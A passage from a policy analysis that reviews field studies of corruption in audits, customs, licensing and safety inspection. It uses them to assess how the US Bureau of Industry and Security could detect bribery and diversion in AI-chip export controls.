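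The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained above the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where a plant had reason to expect punishment. BIS would get less out of honest inspectors, because it has failed to put some buyers with bad inspection results on its watch list.

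### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately and every plant in the reformed group got all four. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some would work alone. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors on a flat fee still have a reason to be lenient, since being lenient helps them win the next contract. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them. And without back-checks, an auditor who gets a higher fee can still take a bribe.

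The evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second. The other plants showed no similar jump. Accuracy pay probably made auditors more truthful, but this is a comparison over time, so anything else that changed for the reformed plants at that moment could have had the same effect. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately when one of their plants had recently received a surprise visit.

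To copy the Gujarat package for the laboratories that test chips under the January 2026 rule, BIS itself would have to assign each laboratory, pay it from a fund that all exporters pay into, and retest some of the chips. Adopting only the cheapest of these measures might achieve very little.

The cost would not be a serious obstacle. Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. Even a hundred times that cost would be small compared with the value of a shipment of several hundred AI chips.

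Two years is a short test, though, and Duflo and colleagues point out that the back-checkers might in time start colluding with the auditors. The board was still convinced enough to act. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, the board was changing its regulations to make audits independent.

### Random inspections and the value of discretion

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, on the board's own inspectors. Officials who choose which plants to visit can take bribes to leave a plant off the list, so removing their discretion looks like an obvious safeguard. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes a sample of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers gave the board enough money to inspect 481 of them about three times a year, with the extra visits timed at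 random.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the rate of inspection doubled but compliance rose only slightly. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits chosen by the pollution board. When left to choose, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the experiment to build a model of the board's choices, and estimated that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the board had poor information about pollution.

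The factor of three comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It also doesn't prove that the board's officials were honest. Some may well have sold protection, but if so, the damage was smaller than the benefit of letting people who knew the plants choose which ones to inspect.

For chips, this is a reason not to replace the judgement of BIS specialists with a lottery. With fewer than 200 checks a year after shipment, random selection would send most inspectors to ordinary buyers of ordinary goods. A small lottery alongside the chosen checks would weaken enforcement much less. If a random check is a third as effective as a chosen one, moving a tenth of all checks to a lottery would reduce their total effect by about 7%, and probably by less, since the specialists would give up their least promising targets first. The lottery would also mean that no specialist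 could guarantee to a smuggler that no inspector would come.

Random assignment helped in the Gujarat audit experiment, where the researchers chose the auditor at random, but did little in the inspection experiment, where they chose the plant at random. A government can let its experts choose the site and still use a lottery to decide who goes there.

### Certain audits of Indonesian village roads

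Whereas the Gujarat auditors checked private firms, Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied officials handling public money in 608 villages on Java that were about to build a gravel road. Each village had a grant of roughly $8,800 from a national programme, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken had randomly chosen villages told that the agency would certainly audit their projects. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

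To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what the road had cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and the village's accounts as missing money. Some material always gets lost in building, so he also built four short test roads, where he knew nobody had stolen anything, and used them to correct the estimate.

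In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were, a reduction of about eight percentage points. The estimated reduction ranged from five to nine points depending on the method and on whether Olken included smaller works such as drains, and the lowest estimate was not statistically significant. The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the reduction, because villages audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit.

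Almost a fifth of the money disappeared even though the officials knew that auditors were coming. Villages with worse paperwork scores from the auditors also had more money missing, so the audits were of some use. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had broken the purchasing rules and 17% lacked receipts. These faults can be signs of theft but don't prove it, so a prosecutor could do little with them. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had something to lose even without a prosecution. In those villages, the missing share fell to about 6%.

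BIS has the same problem with an "unverified" end-use check, which is suspicious but does not show that anyone diverted the chips, let alone took a bribe. Additional inspections would help more if they produced evidence that could support a penalty, or if a suspicious result had its own consequence, such as an automatic halt to the buyer's licences.

#### Jobs for relatives

The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since about 30% of all the households surveyed had such work.

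The officials may have replaced theft with favours that the auditors ignored. Or, with an audit coming, they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because other well-connected villagers did not see a similar increase in hiring, but he calls the evidence suggestive. If he is right, a crackdown on cash bribes in export licensing could push companies towards favours that no auditor looks for, such as a job for an official's son or a well-paid position for the official after leaving government.

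#### Reports from villagers

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages his staff handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others they added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small and not statistically significant.

The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, probably because workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay. Nobody had the same personal interest in the amount of gravel. The comment forms reduced missing money only where schools handed them out. Where neighbourhood heads handed them out, comments were more favourable and the theft continued, which suggests that the heads gave the forms to their friends. An anonymous hotline for BIS staff or chip company employees would have the same weakness if the managers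 it might expose controlled who heard about it or who read the messages.

The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken estimated a net benefit of around $250 per village after counting villagers' time, the cost of raising taxes and the longer life of a better road. He suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for much less money, but did not test this. He warned that officials who met the same auditors year after year might learn how to bribe them, which is another reason to rotate auditors.

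### Driving licences in Delhi

An export licence is like a driving licence in that an official has to judge whether the applicant qualifies. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007), in *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, followed 822 people who wanted a licence in Delhi. They promised one group a bonus of 2,000 rupees for getting the licence quickly, gave another group free driving lessons, and gave a third group neither. They later gave the participants a surprise driving test, separate from the official one.

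Both the bonus and the lessons helped people get licences, but people in the bonus group were also more likely to pay more than the official fee and to get a licence without knowing how to drive. The bribery in Delhi was unfair to good drivers and also put bad ones on the road.

Applicants made these payments to agents rather than officials. The agents advertised their help with the paperwork and knew the staff at the licensing office. The researchers sent them actors posing as applicants with different problems. Agents readily offered to get a licence for someone who could not drive, but were less willing when the applicant lacked proof of age or address. A likely reason is that a supervisor can notice years later that a document is missing from the file, whereas the only record of a driving test is the examiner's word.

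Good drivers also used agents. Officials often failed applicants who came without one, apparently with little regard to how well they drove. The same agent could therefore pass on an extortive bribe from a skilled driver and a collusive bribe from an unskilled one, and both looked to outsiders like a fee for services. The researchers could not see how much of the fee reached officials and did not test any remedy.

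Export licensing also has intermediaries, such as consultants, lawyers and customs brokers, and most of their work is legitimate. The Delhi results suggest watching whether applicants with a particular adviser win approval more often than similar applicants without one. They also suggest that the easiest parts of a licence decision to sell are those that leave little to check afterwards. An officer's opinion that a buyer "seems reliable" leaves much less to check than a forged ownership certificate does, unless the officer has to write down the evidence for it.

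### Bonuses for tax collectors in Punjab

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat seems to have worked, but a bonus can also raise the price of a bribe without ending bribery. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) tested performance pay for property tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 482 tax districts to three bonus schemes and a comparison group. After two years, revenue was about 10% higher in the districts with bonuses. The simplest scheme, which paid for revenue alone, raised it by about 14%.

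The extra money came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax than before, but they reported paying higher bribes. If a collector earns 30 rupees for every extra 100 rupees of tax, an owner who wants the collector to overlook 1,000 rupees must offer at least 300 to replace the lost bonus. Some owners refuse and pay the tax, while the others pay the larger bribe. The theory of incentive pay predicts this result when the reward is too small to prevent every bribe.

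The collector's bonus in Punjab depended on a number he could agree on with the taxpayer, whereas the auditor's bonus in Gujarat depended on someone else's measurement. So an auditor in Gujarat who agreed with a plant to report a false number risked losing money. A bonus for BIS inspectors should therefore reward findings that match a back-check, as in Gujarat.

### Few cases and large bribes

These experiments involved hundreds of plants, villages or applicants, and the stakes in each case were small. An audit team in Gujarat could earn about $13,500 a year from a maximum of 15 plants at 45,000 rupees each. If a false report had a 20% chance of exposure and exposure would cost the team a year's fees, then under the honesty condition this would deter a bribe of up to about $3,400. In the Taiwanese case, the server dealer allegedly received around $286,000 for each server. Back-checks at the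 Gujarat rate would need far heavier penalties to deter a smuggler with that much money.

The small number of checks would also limit what BIS could learn by repeating some of them. If BIS repeated a fifth of the 174 checks it made after shipment in fiscal year 2024, it would repeat about 35. If one report in twenty was false, there would be about nine false reports, and the repeat visits would catch about two of them. This could be enough to deter an officer from filing a false report. But BIS would need many years to learn whether the policy worked or which officers had a suspicious record, whereas Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 pollution readings.

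Having many readings also helped them to deal with honest differences. A plant's pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor and a back-check doesn't prove that the auditor lied, but such differences average out over many readings. Inspecting a single data centre doesn't produce enough readings to average. If a second inspector finds an empty rack ten days after the first reported it full, either the first inspector lied or somebody has moved the chips since. A back-check could tell which only if the first visit left evidence that others can verify, such as dated photographs of serial numbers.

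How well the Gujarat method transfers depends on whether there is a fact to measure. Chip testing fits best, because a second laboratory can run the same test on the same chip. End-use checks fit less well, because the chips may move before a second check. Licensing decisions fit worst, because they rest on a prediction of what a buyer will do, and two honest officers can disagree. If AI models were licensed, another tester could repeat the measurements, but officers would still have to judge whether the results make the model safe enough to release. A second opinion on such judgements can show that a case deserves a closer look, but paying officers to agree with it would mainly teach them to guess what the second reviewer will think.

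Random assignment should lose less of its effectiveness in a small market than back-checks. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few laboratories may be able to test advanced chips. With three laboratories, an exporter could try to befriend all of them in advance. But a laboratory that gets its work by lottery would still have no commercial reason to be lenient, because leniency would not bring it more customers.

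## What customs and port records reveal about corruption

The experiments in Gujarat and Indonesia needed a government willing to take part, and an agency full of bribe-takers would probably refuse. Researchers can instead look for corruption in trade records. Two parties often record the same shipment separately, and a smuggler who falsified one record may not have been able to change the other.

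### The mirror gap

When goods cross a border, the exporting country records what left and the importing country records what arrived. The *mirror gap* is the difference between the two figures. Importers may lie to customs to avoid tax, but exporters usually have no reason to lie, so economists use the export figure as an estimate of the true one.

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. They defined the gap as the log of the export value minus the log of the import value. If Hong Kong reports exporting $100 million of chairs and China reports importing $80 million, the gap is ln(100) − ln(80), or about 0.22.

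One gap of this size proves little, because clerks make mistakes and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. But honest mistakes should not depend on the tax rate. Fisman and Wei found that each extra percentage point of tax (tariff plus value-added tax) widened the gap by about 3%. If China raised the tax on chairs from 30% to 40% and the same number of chairs crossed the border, this estimate implies that reported imports would fall from $80 million to about $60 million and tax revenue would stay at about $24 million.

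The records also suggest that importers declared highly taxed products as similar ones with lower taxes, because the gap for a product was larger when similar products carried a lower tax. For example, in 1996, tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the items with the highest tax than for those with the lowest. After China introduced uniform rates for furniture in 1997, the difference in gaps shrank to about 3%.

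The average gap across all products was negative, meaning that China reported more imports than Hong Kong reported exports. This is probably because Hong Kong handled over five times as many goods from elsewhere as it exported of its own, and Chinese customs recorded some of them as coming from Hong Kong. In the chair example, if Chinese officials wrongly added $40 million of Taiwanese chairs to the $80 million, the gap would become −0.18 and hide the missing $20 million. Fisman and Wei could still detect evasion because this error had no obvious connection to the tax rate, but anyone who looks only at the size of a gap could be misled by it.

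A mirror gap is also evidence of false declarations rather than of bribery, because the trade figures look the same whether the importer fooled the customs officer or bribed them.

### Evasion through Hong Kong

Smugglers may also choose a route because someone along it knows how to get goods past customs. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2007) examines why so much of the world's trade with China passed through Hong Kong. China charged the same tariff whichever way the goods came, so the tariff should not have affected the route. Yet for each extra percentage point of tariff, the share of a product's exports that went through Hong Kong rose by 0.29 percentage points. Products that were mostly exempt from tariffs showed no such link.

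At the average tariff of 19%, this adds up to 5.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong. That is probably the upper end of the plausible range. When Fisman and colleagues followed the same products over time, which removes fixed differences between products, the estimate fell to 0.11, and evasion would then explain only about a tenth of the trade.

The study does not accuse Hong Kong's customs service of corruption, and it relies on the service's figures being accurate. The traders' advantage was in getting goods across the Chinese border. An earlier version, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005), found no link between tariffs and trade through Singapore, which had a reputation for low corruption. That finding offers little reassurance about chip controls, because it concerns Chinese tariffs around 2000. Even a port with honest officers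 can be useful to smugglers who break another country's export rules.

### Matching inspectors with brokers in Madagascar

Mirror gaps cannot identify a corrupt official, but a customs service's internal records sometimes can. The best example is *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021), a study of Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. The port had about 16 inspectors, each responsible for around $17 million of tax a year. They earned roughly $11,000, or 21 times the country's income per person, and received 5 to 20% of the fines they issued. In principle, this pay gave them a lot to lose and a good reason to find fraud. But in a nationwide survey of inspectors, only 6% said that the service punished unethical conduct.

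Importers in Madagascar use licensed brokers to file their customs declarations. To stop brokers from choosing a friendly inspector, a computer was supposed to send each declaration to whichever inspector on duty had the fewest cases waiting. Faster inspectors would get more declarations overall, but no inspector should have received an unusually large share of any one broker's.

Chalendard and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often each inspector in Toamasina would handle each broker's declarations by chance. About 10% of declarations belonged to pairs that met far more often than chance would explain. For example, a broker there files an average of 173 declarations in six months, so an inspector who handles a sixteenth of the port's work should get about 11 of them. If that inspector got 40, luck would not be a believable explanation.

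An innocent software fault could have caused this, so the researchers checked the contents of those declarations and how inspectors treated them. The goods carried higher taxes, and brokers had declared them at suspiciously low prices. Even so, inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. For every 10 percentage points that an inspector's share of a broker's declarations exceeded the expected share, clearance took about 20% less time and the chance of a fraud report fell by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 8%. The researchers found no suspicious pairs among declarations that owed no tax, where brokers had nothing to gain from a friendly inspector.

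Chalendard and colleagues did not observe any bribes directly, but other evidence also suggested bribery. Most of the manipulation happened in the computer system before the port manager could reassign cases. An outside auditor noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, and also that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations."

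#### The cost and who caused it

Without the scheme, the suspicious declarations would have brought in an estimated 26% more tax, and the port as a whole 3% more. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the lost tax and five brokers for 71.5%.

The worst inspectors appeared to perform well. The inspector responsible for the largest losses in a half-year collected about $6.5 million in tax, compared with an average of $4.8 million, because the scheme steered the most valuable shipments to that inspector. A manager who judged staff by revenue would have promoted the wrong people. BIS could make the same mistake if it judged licensing officers by the number or value of the cases they closed.

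#### What happened after the reform

The head of customs responded by punishing several inspectors and suspending the head of IT. In November 2017 he also put GasyNet, an outside company that already did risk analysis for the port, in charge of assigning declarations to inspectors. GasyNet used its own software to assign them at random, and the suspicious pairs almost disappeared.

The suspicious pairs came back about four months later. Customs IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of a new declaration. Without it, GasyNet could not assign an inspector, and the old partners could pair up again. The staff withheld about 7% of declarations this way, including some from brokers who probably just happened to file while the message was off. Suspicious pairs remained rare among the declarations that GasyNet did assign.

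GasyNet's lottery therefore worked, but customs still controlled which declarations entered it. GasyNet discovered the manipulation by comparing its own list with the list of declarations that had cleared customs. The customs service eventually stopped it with better computer systems, but by then the manipulation had cost an estimated 2.6% of the port's tax revenue since the reform, nearly as much as the original scheme. If BIS used a lottery to assign chip-testing laboratories, someone outside the office that ran it would need to compare the shipments in the lottery with those that left the country.

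The method cannot detect corruption if every inspector takes bribes, because brokers then have no reason to seek out a particular one and the assignments look random. It also misses a broker who bribes an inspector after a fair draw. The 3% is the cost of only one scheme, so total losses from corruption at the port may have been much higher.

### Bribes at two African ports

To learn what officials charge, researchers need someone who sees the payments. For *Corruption and firm behavior*, Sequeira and Djankov (2014) recruited eight clearing agents, who take goods through customs for importers, to record bribes on a random sample of 1,300 shipments through Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa. Agents paid bribes on 53% of shipments in Maputo and about a third in Durban, and the average bribe was three times as high in Maputo.

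The agents may have left some bribes out of their reports. They reported about 15% fewer when observers accompanied them for part of the study, which the observers attributed to officials behaving better in company. This modestly supports sending two people on an end-use check.

Mozambican importers mostly paid collusive bribes to avoid tariffs, often just 0.2% of the duty owed. The briber's expected gain limits the size of a bribe, but the price can be far lower when officials have little fear of punishment. In the Taiwanese server case, 0.2% of the alleged $286,000 per server would be about $570. A customs officer could easily hide a payment that small, and bank monitoring would be unlikely to catch it.

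South African companies faced extortive bribes at the same port. They owed no Mozambican tariff on goods passing through, but they had to leave a refundable deposit based on what the tariff would have been, and officials could threaten to raise it. Companies whose goods fell under a high Mozambican tariff were willing to travel an extra 319 kilometres on average to use Durban instead. In the most extreme case, the detour cost three times as much as the bribe. Companies told the researchers they disliked not knowing how much officials would demand. A corrupt port can lose honest customers while it gains smugglers, which would make its traffic more suspicious over time.

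The comparison of Maputo and Durban raises a doubt about staff rotation, which reduced bribery in Abbink's laboratory game. Customs officers in Maputo sometimes stayed in a post for only six weeks, and Sequeira and Djankov suggest that this gave them a reason to take as many bribes as they could before they moved. But Maputo also required agents to hand in documents in person, while Durban processed them online, so two ports are not enough to tell which difference mattered.

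### Smuggling that moves elsewhere

Even honest inspections may only shift evasion to another route. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) studies the Philippines, which hired private firms to inspect imports from nine Asian countries and territories before shipment. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large orders into small ones. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. The paper compares these imports with those from the rest of the world, which did not need preshipment inspection.

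The share of imports arriving in shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. But the share going to export processing zones, where factories could import materials duty-free and without inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang found no overall reduction in the use of these channels. Some companies may have moved into the zones legally, but local sources said others sold zone imports on the domestic market. Yang estimated that the government lost $36.8 million over 15 months, because it spent $28 million on extra inspections and lost more duty in the zones than it gained elsewhere.

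More goods moved to the zones when tariffs and import volumes were high, which fits a simple model of smuggling. Suppose a chip smuggler can use either shell companies, which cost $1 million to set up and $50,000 per server, or a real data centre as a front, which costs $10 million to set up and $10,000 per server. The data centre is cheaper only above 225 servers. If better enforcement doubles the cost of using shell companies to $100,000 per server, the data centre becomes cheaper above 100 servers. Smugglers who switch then pay less for each additional server than they did before enforcement improved, so they may smuggle more.

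The November 2026 chip rule resembles the Philippine one because it singles out five high-risk countries and exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent. Yang's results suggest watching for more orders from neighbouring countries and from newly formed American parents. Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in Florida, shows that an American address is not hard to get.

### Looking for diverted AI servers in trade data

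Governments still use mirror gaps. According to a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), the gap between the exports to the United States that China reported and the imports from China that the United States reported had grown by another $25 billion in a year, partly because importers underreported. Finding AI servers in such figures is harder.

Trade codes are the most basic obstacle. According to World Trade Atlas (2026), a data website, the broad international codes for chips and computers do not separate AI processors from other products. Fisman and Wei could compare products taxed at different rates, but a server that needs a US licence may have the same code as one that does not. BACI, a widely used trade database, also places Taiwan, a major source of AI servers, in a group called "Other Asia, nes".

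A mirror gap also requires one accurate record. The Gatekeeper defendants allegedly declared chips as "adapters", and if a shipment is declared that way at both ends, the two countries' figures will agree. Finally, many goods pass through Singapore and Malaysia on their way elsewhere, so these countries' figures are prone to the same recording errors that made Hong Kong's average gap negative.

Attempts to use trade data on AI hardware have so far been fairly crude. The researcher Lennart Heim noticed that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The rise is not clear evidence of smuggling, because buyers were also rushing to get hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, and Malaysia was a possible site for new data centres. The figure also doesn't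 show how much hardware later left Malaysia. The $160 million of chips in Operation Gatekeeper would have been less than a tenth of that month's trade, so normal monthly variation could hide even a large smuggling case.

To measure tariff evasion more carefully, the US Commerce Department looked for identical products that entered a region of Mexico, India or Vietnam from China and left that region for the United States in the same quarter. It estimated that $67 billion of goods took such routes in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*. Analysts could look for servers that enter Malaysia from Taiwan and leave for China in the same way, but they would also count legitimate trade. For example, China's imports of chipmaking tools from Southeast Asia rose recently, and an analyst quoted by Nikkei Asia in *China Loads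 Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* attributed this mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories there.

A more promising approach is to compare a company's imports with the hardware in its data centres. If a company imports 10,000 servers, exports 1,000 and has 7,000 in its data centres, it has to explain where the other 2,000 are. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Chips in storage or at another site could account for some of the difference. This comparison does not depend on trade codes, and false export papers do not change the number of chips in a data centre, but someone has to count the chips honestly.

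The Madagascar test could also work in Southeast Asia, provided a customs service assigns its officers by a known rule and keeps a record of it. Server shipments alone would be too few, so customs would have to include the brokers' other shipments as well. Suppose 46 brokers each handled ten server shipments, divided at random among 16 officers. The chance that a particular officer would get four or more from a particular broker is about 1 in 420, so one or two of the 736 possible pairs would reach that number by luck.

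BIS has more data, with about 30,500 licence applications a year. It could check whether certain law firms or consultants get the same licensing officer unusually often, and whether that officer approves their applications faster. If BIS assigns cases by technical expertise, it would have to compare officers who handle the same kind of product, since a chip exporter's applications would naturally keep going to the chip specialists.

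## Safety inspections, political connections and deaths

The scheme at Toamasina cost Madagascar tax revenue, but people can die when officials sell passing results on driving tests or safety inspections. Deaths are harder to hide than missing tax, so researchers can also use safety records to measure the harm from corrupt inspection.

### Truck licences for sale in Illinois

On 8 November 1994, a metal part fell off a truck on a motorway in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. A van ran over it and the van's fuel tank caught fire, killing six children of Scott and Janet Willis. The truck driver, Ricardo Guzman, had a licence from the office of the Illinois Secretary of State, which tests the state's drivers. Federal prosecutors later concluded that he had got it through a bribe.

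Employees at several licensing offices near Chicago took bribes to pass truck drivers who had not earned a licence. They were also under pressure to sell tickets to fundraisers for the Secretary of State, George Ryan. They used some of the bribes to buy the tickets, so selling licences could please the boss as well as make them money. Prosecutors counted about $170,000 that reached Ryan's campaign fund this way.

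The office had its own inspector general, Dean Bauer, to investigate such abuses, but Bauer was a friend of Ryan's and owed him the post. When one of Bauer's investigators, Russell Sonneveld, wanted to find out how Guzman had got his licence, Bauer stopped the inquiry. Ryan's office then reorganised the department, and investigators who had looked into licence sales and fundraising lost their positions.

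Federal prosecutors, who did not depend on Ryan for their jobs, began charging licensing staff in 1998, four years after the crash. Ryan still won the governorship that November. The investigation, Operation Safe Road, led to charges against 79 people and more than 70 convictions. Bauer pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received a sentence of a year and a day. In 2006 a jury convicted Ryan of racketeering and fraud, and a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. Much of the case against him concerned state contracts and leases that enriched his friends, and prosecutors did not accuse him of selling licences himself.

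Other drivers reportedly tried to warn Guzman by radio that the part was loose, but he did not know enough English to understand them. Even so, an honest driving test might not have saved the children, since a part can also fall off a competent driver's truck.

The Commerce Department's inspector general, who audited the end-use checks, works outside BIS and so is more independent of its managers than Bauer was of Ryan. An investigator inside BIS would be in Bauer's position if the officials under suspicion could close the inquiry or reassign its staff.

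### Former officials in Chinese companies

One crash cannot show how often corrupt or friendly inspection leads to deaths. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) looked for a link between political connections and deaths at 276 listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. They counted a company as connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a government post of at least that rank in the province or capital.

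Between 2008 and 2013, politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about one death every 14 months instead of one every four years.

Connected companies were larger and more common in construction and coal mining, which could explain some of this gap. After Fisman and Wang allowed for industry, province, sales and state ownership, the death rate at connected companies was still about three times as high as at other companies. They also compared death rates within the same company before and after a former official joined or left. The rate was more than twice as high while the official was there, so permanent differences between companies, such as a deeper mine, cannot explain the result.

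Connected companies are unlikely to have recorded more deaths just because they reported them more honestly, since good connections should make it easier to hide a death. Accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal, were also about three times as common at connected companies. Former officials don't seem to have been bad managers in general, since their companies made higher profits.

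A company might also have hired a former mayor because it was about to take on riskier work, which is harder to rule out. Fisman and Wang argue that, if so, investors would have expected the former official to protect the company after an accident. But connected companies' share prices fell about 8% further than other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. This makes the explanation less likely, though a company could still have hired a former official to get permits for a dangerous expansion. Fisman and Wang call their evidence suggestive.

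To find out how political connections might cause deaths, the researchers searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations. The table covers companies that were connected in some years and not in others.

| Share of company-years with a reported major safety violation | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Years without a death | 0% | 4.6% |
| Years with a death | 16% | 15.8% |

Political connections seem to have kept inspectors away until someone died, but not afterwards. However, the difference in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and newspapers may have been reluctant to write about powerful managers. Pollution fines also suggest that connections protected companies. The same companies were fined in 7% of the years when they were connected and 17% of the years when they were not.

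Companies often lost their former official after a fatal accident, but the official's career usually continued. In 26 cases where a company lost its connection in the year after a death, 19 of the former officials moved to other senior company jobs. Their next best job was about as good as the one they lost, so under Becker and Stigler's honesty condition, dismissal did little to deter them.

#### No safety, no promotion

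Chinese officials had traditionally won promotion by delivering economic growth. From 2005, some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion if deaths in their area exceeded a target. In provinces that introduced such a rule during the study period, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at others.

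Deaths were falling across China at the time, which could account for the 30% but does not explain why connected companies improved so much more. Once Fisman and Wang controlled for the national trend, the gap between connected and other companies almost disappeared in provinces with the rule. But the provinces chose whether and when to adopt it, and those that relied more on coal mining were more likely to do so. Officials who could lose a promotion over a death also had a new reason to hide it, so some of the improvement may be due to unreported deaths.

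Some companies may also have used their connections to avoid pollution fines instead. Under the new rules, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to be fined for pollution, whereas without the rules there was little difference. This estimate became less certain when Fisman and Wang compared each company with itself over time. The pattern resembles what happened in Olken's Indonesian villages, where audits reduced theft but more officials' relatives got jobs.

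Applying the same promotion rule at BIS would be risky. A workplace death is usually discovered whether or not an inspector looks for it, but diverted chips may stay hidden unless somebody searches for them. An officer whose promotion depended on a low number of known diversions would have a good reason not to search.

### Coal mines under local control

An inspector's local ties can matter as much as a company's. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, studied the effects of a reform in China's coal industry. In March 1998 the central government gave provinces management of its main state coal mines, which were losing money, and the power to inspect them. The provinces also received the mines' taxes, so a province that closed a dangerous mine lost revenue. In February 2001 the central government took back safety supervision but left management with the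 provinces.

Jia and Nie's 2011 draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, illustrates collusion with a 2001 mine flood in Nandan County that killed 81 miners. Local officials helped the owner cover it up. It later emerged that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan (about $410,000) in bribes over the previous two years.

Death rates at the state mines rose during the three years of local control. The rise could have had many causes, since the mines' management and finances changed along with their inspectors. Jia and Nie therefore compared provinces by whether the deputy governor responsible for safety had been born there, which was true of 43% of the deputies. They assumed that locally born deputies had more local friends whom they could trust with a secret deal.

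The death rate under local control was about twice as high in provinces with a native-born deputy. The deputy's birthplace made no clear difference before 1998 or after 2001. If native-born deputies had been sent to provinces with more dangerous mines, the gap should have appeared in those years too. The result also held when Jia and Nie compared the same deputy under local and central control.

The study does not show that anyone paid bribes. A native-born deputy may have spared a dangerous mine to protect his neighbours' jobs, which would be just as deadly but not bribery. The statistics are also fairly weak. They cover 22 provinces and only three years of local control, the results for the number of accidents were imprecise, and the main result was only borderline significant when the margin of error was calculated more strictly. The published version reports only that decentralisation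 "is correlated with" more deaths.

Chip controls create a similar conflict of interest when the United States relies on a foreign government to look for smuggled chips. A government that wants to attract data centres has something to lose if its inspectors find that one of them is a front. BIS's own officers do not have this conflict, but they make few visits and know less about local companies.

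### Donor cars in Mexico City

In 2003, most drivers in Mexico City had to take their cars for an emissions test twice a year at one of 80 licensed centres, nearly all of them private. To make cheating difficult, the government had computers read the emissions directly from the exhaust, so technicians could not type in a false number, and had cameras film the tests. But technicians still had to type in the car's details. For a bribe, they tested a clean "donor car" and entered the details of a dirty one.

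Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, found a way to detect this in the test records. If a technician uses one donor car for several customers, the computer records nearly identical emissions for consecutive cars that are very different. In an honest centre, one car's emissions should not help predict the next car's, once the researcher has allowed for age, make, engine size and mileage.

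According to Oliva's 2012 version of the paper, 63 of the 80 centres showed this pattern, when chance would have produced about four. A badly adjusted machine could also make readings similar, and so could a company bringing in several cars together. Oliva therefore allowed for differences between machines and for the emissions of cars in neighbouring lanes. Readings were most similar between tests less than five minutes apart, as expected if the technician had left the same car connected. These adjustments may have missed some groups of similar cars, but such groups are unlikely to explain the pattern at so many centres.

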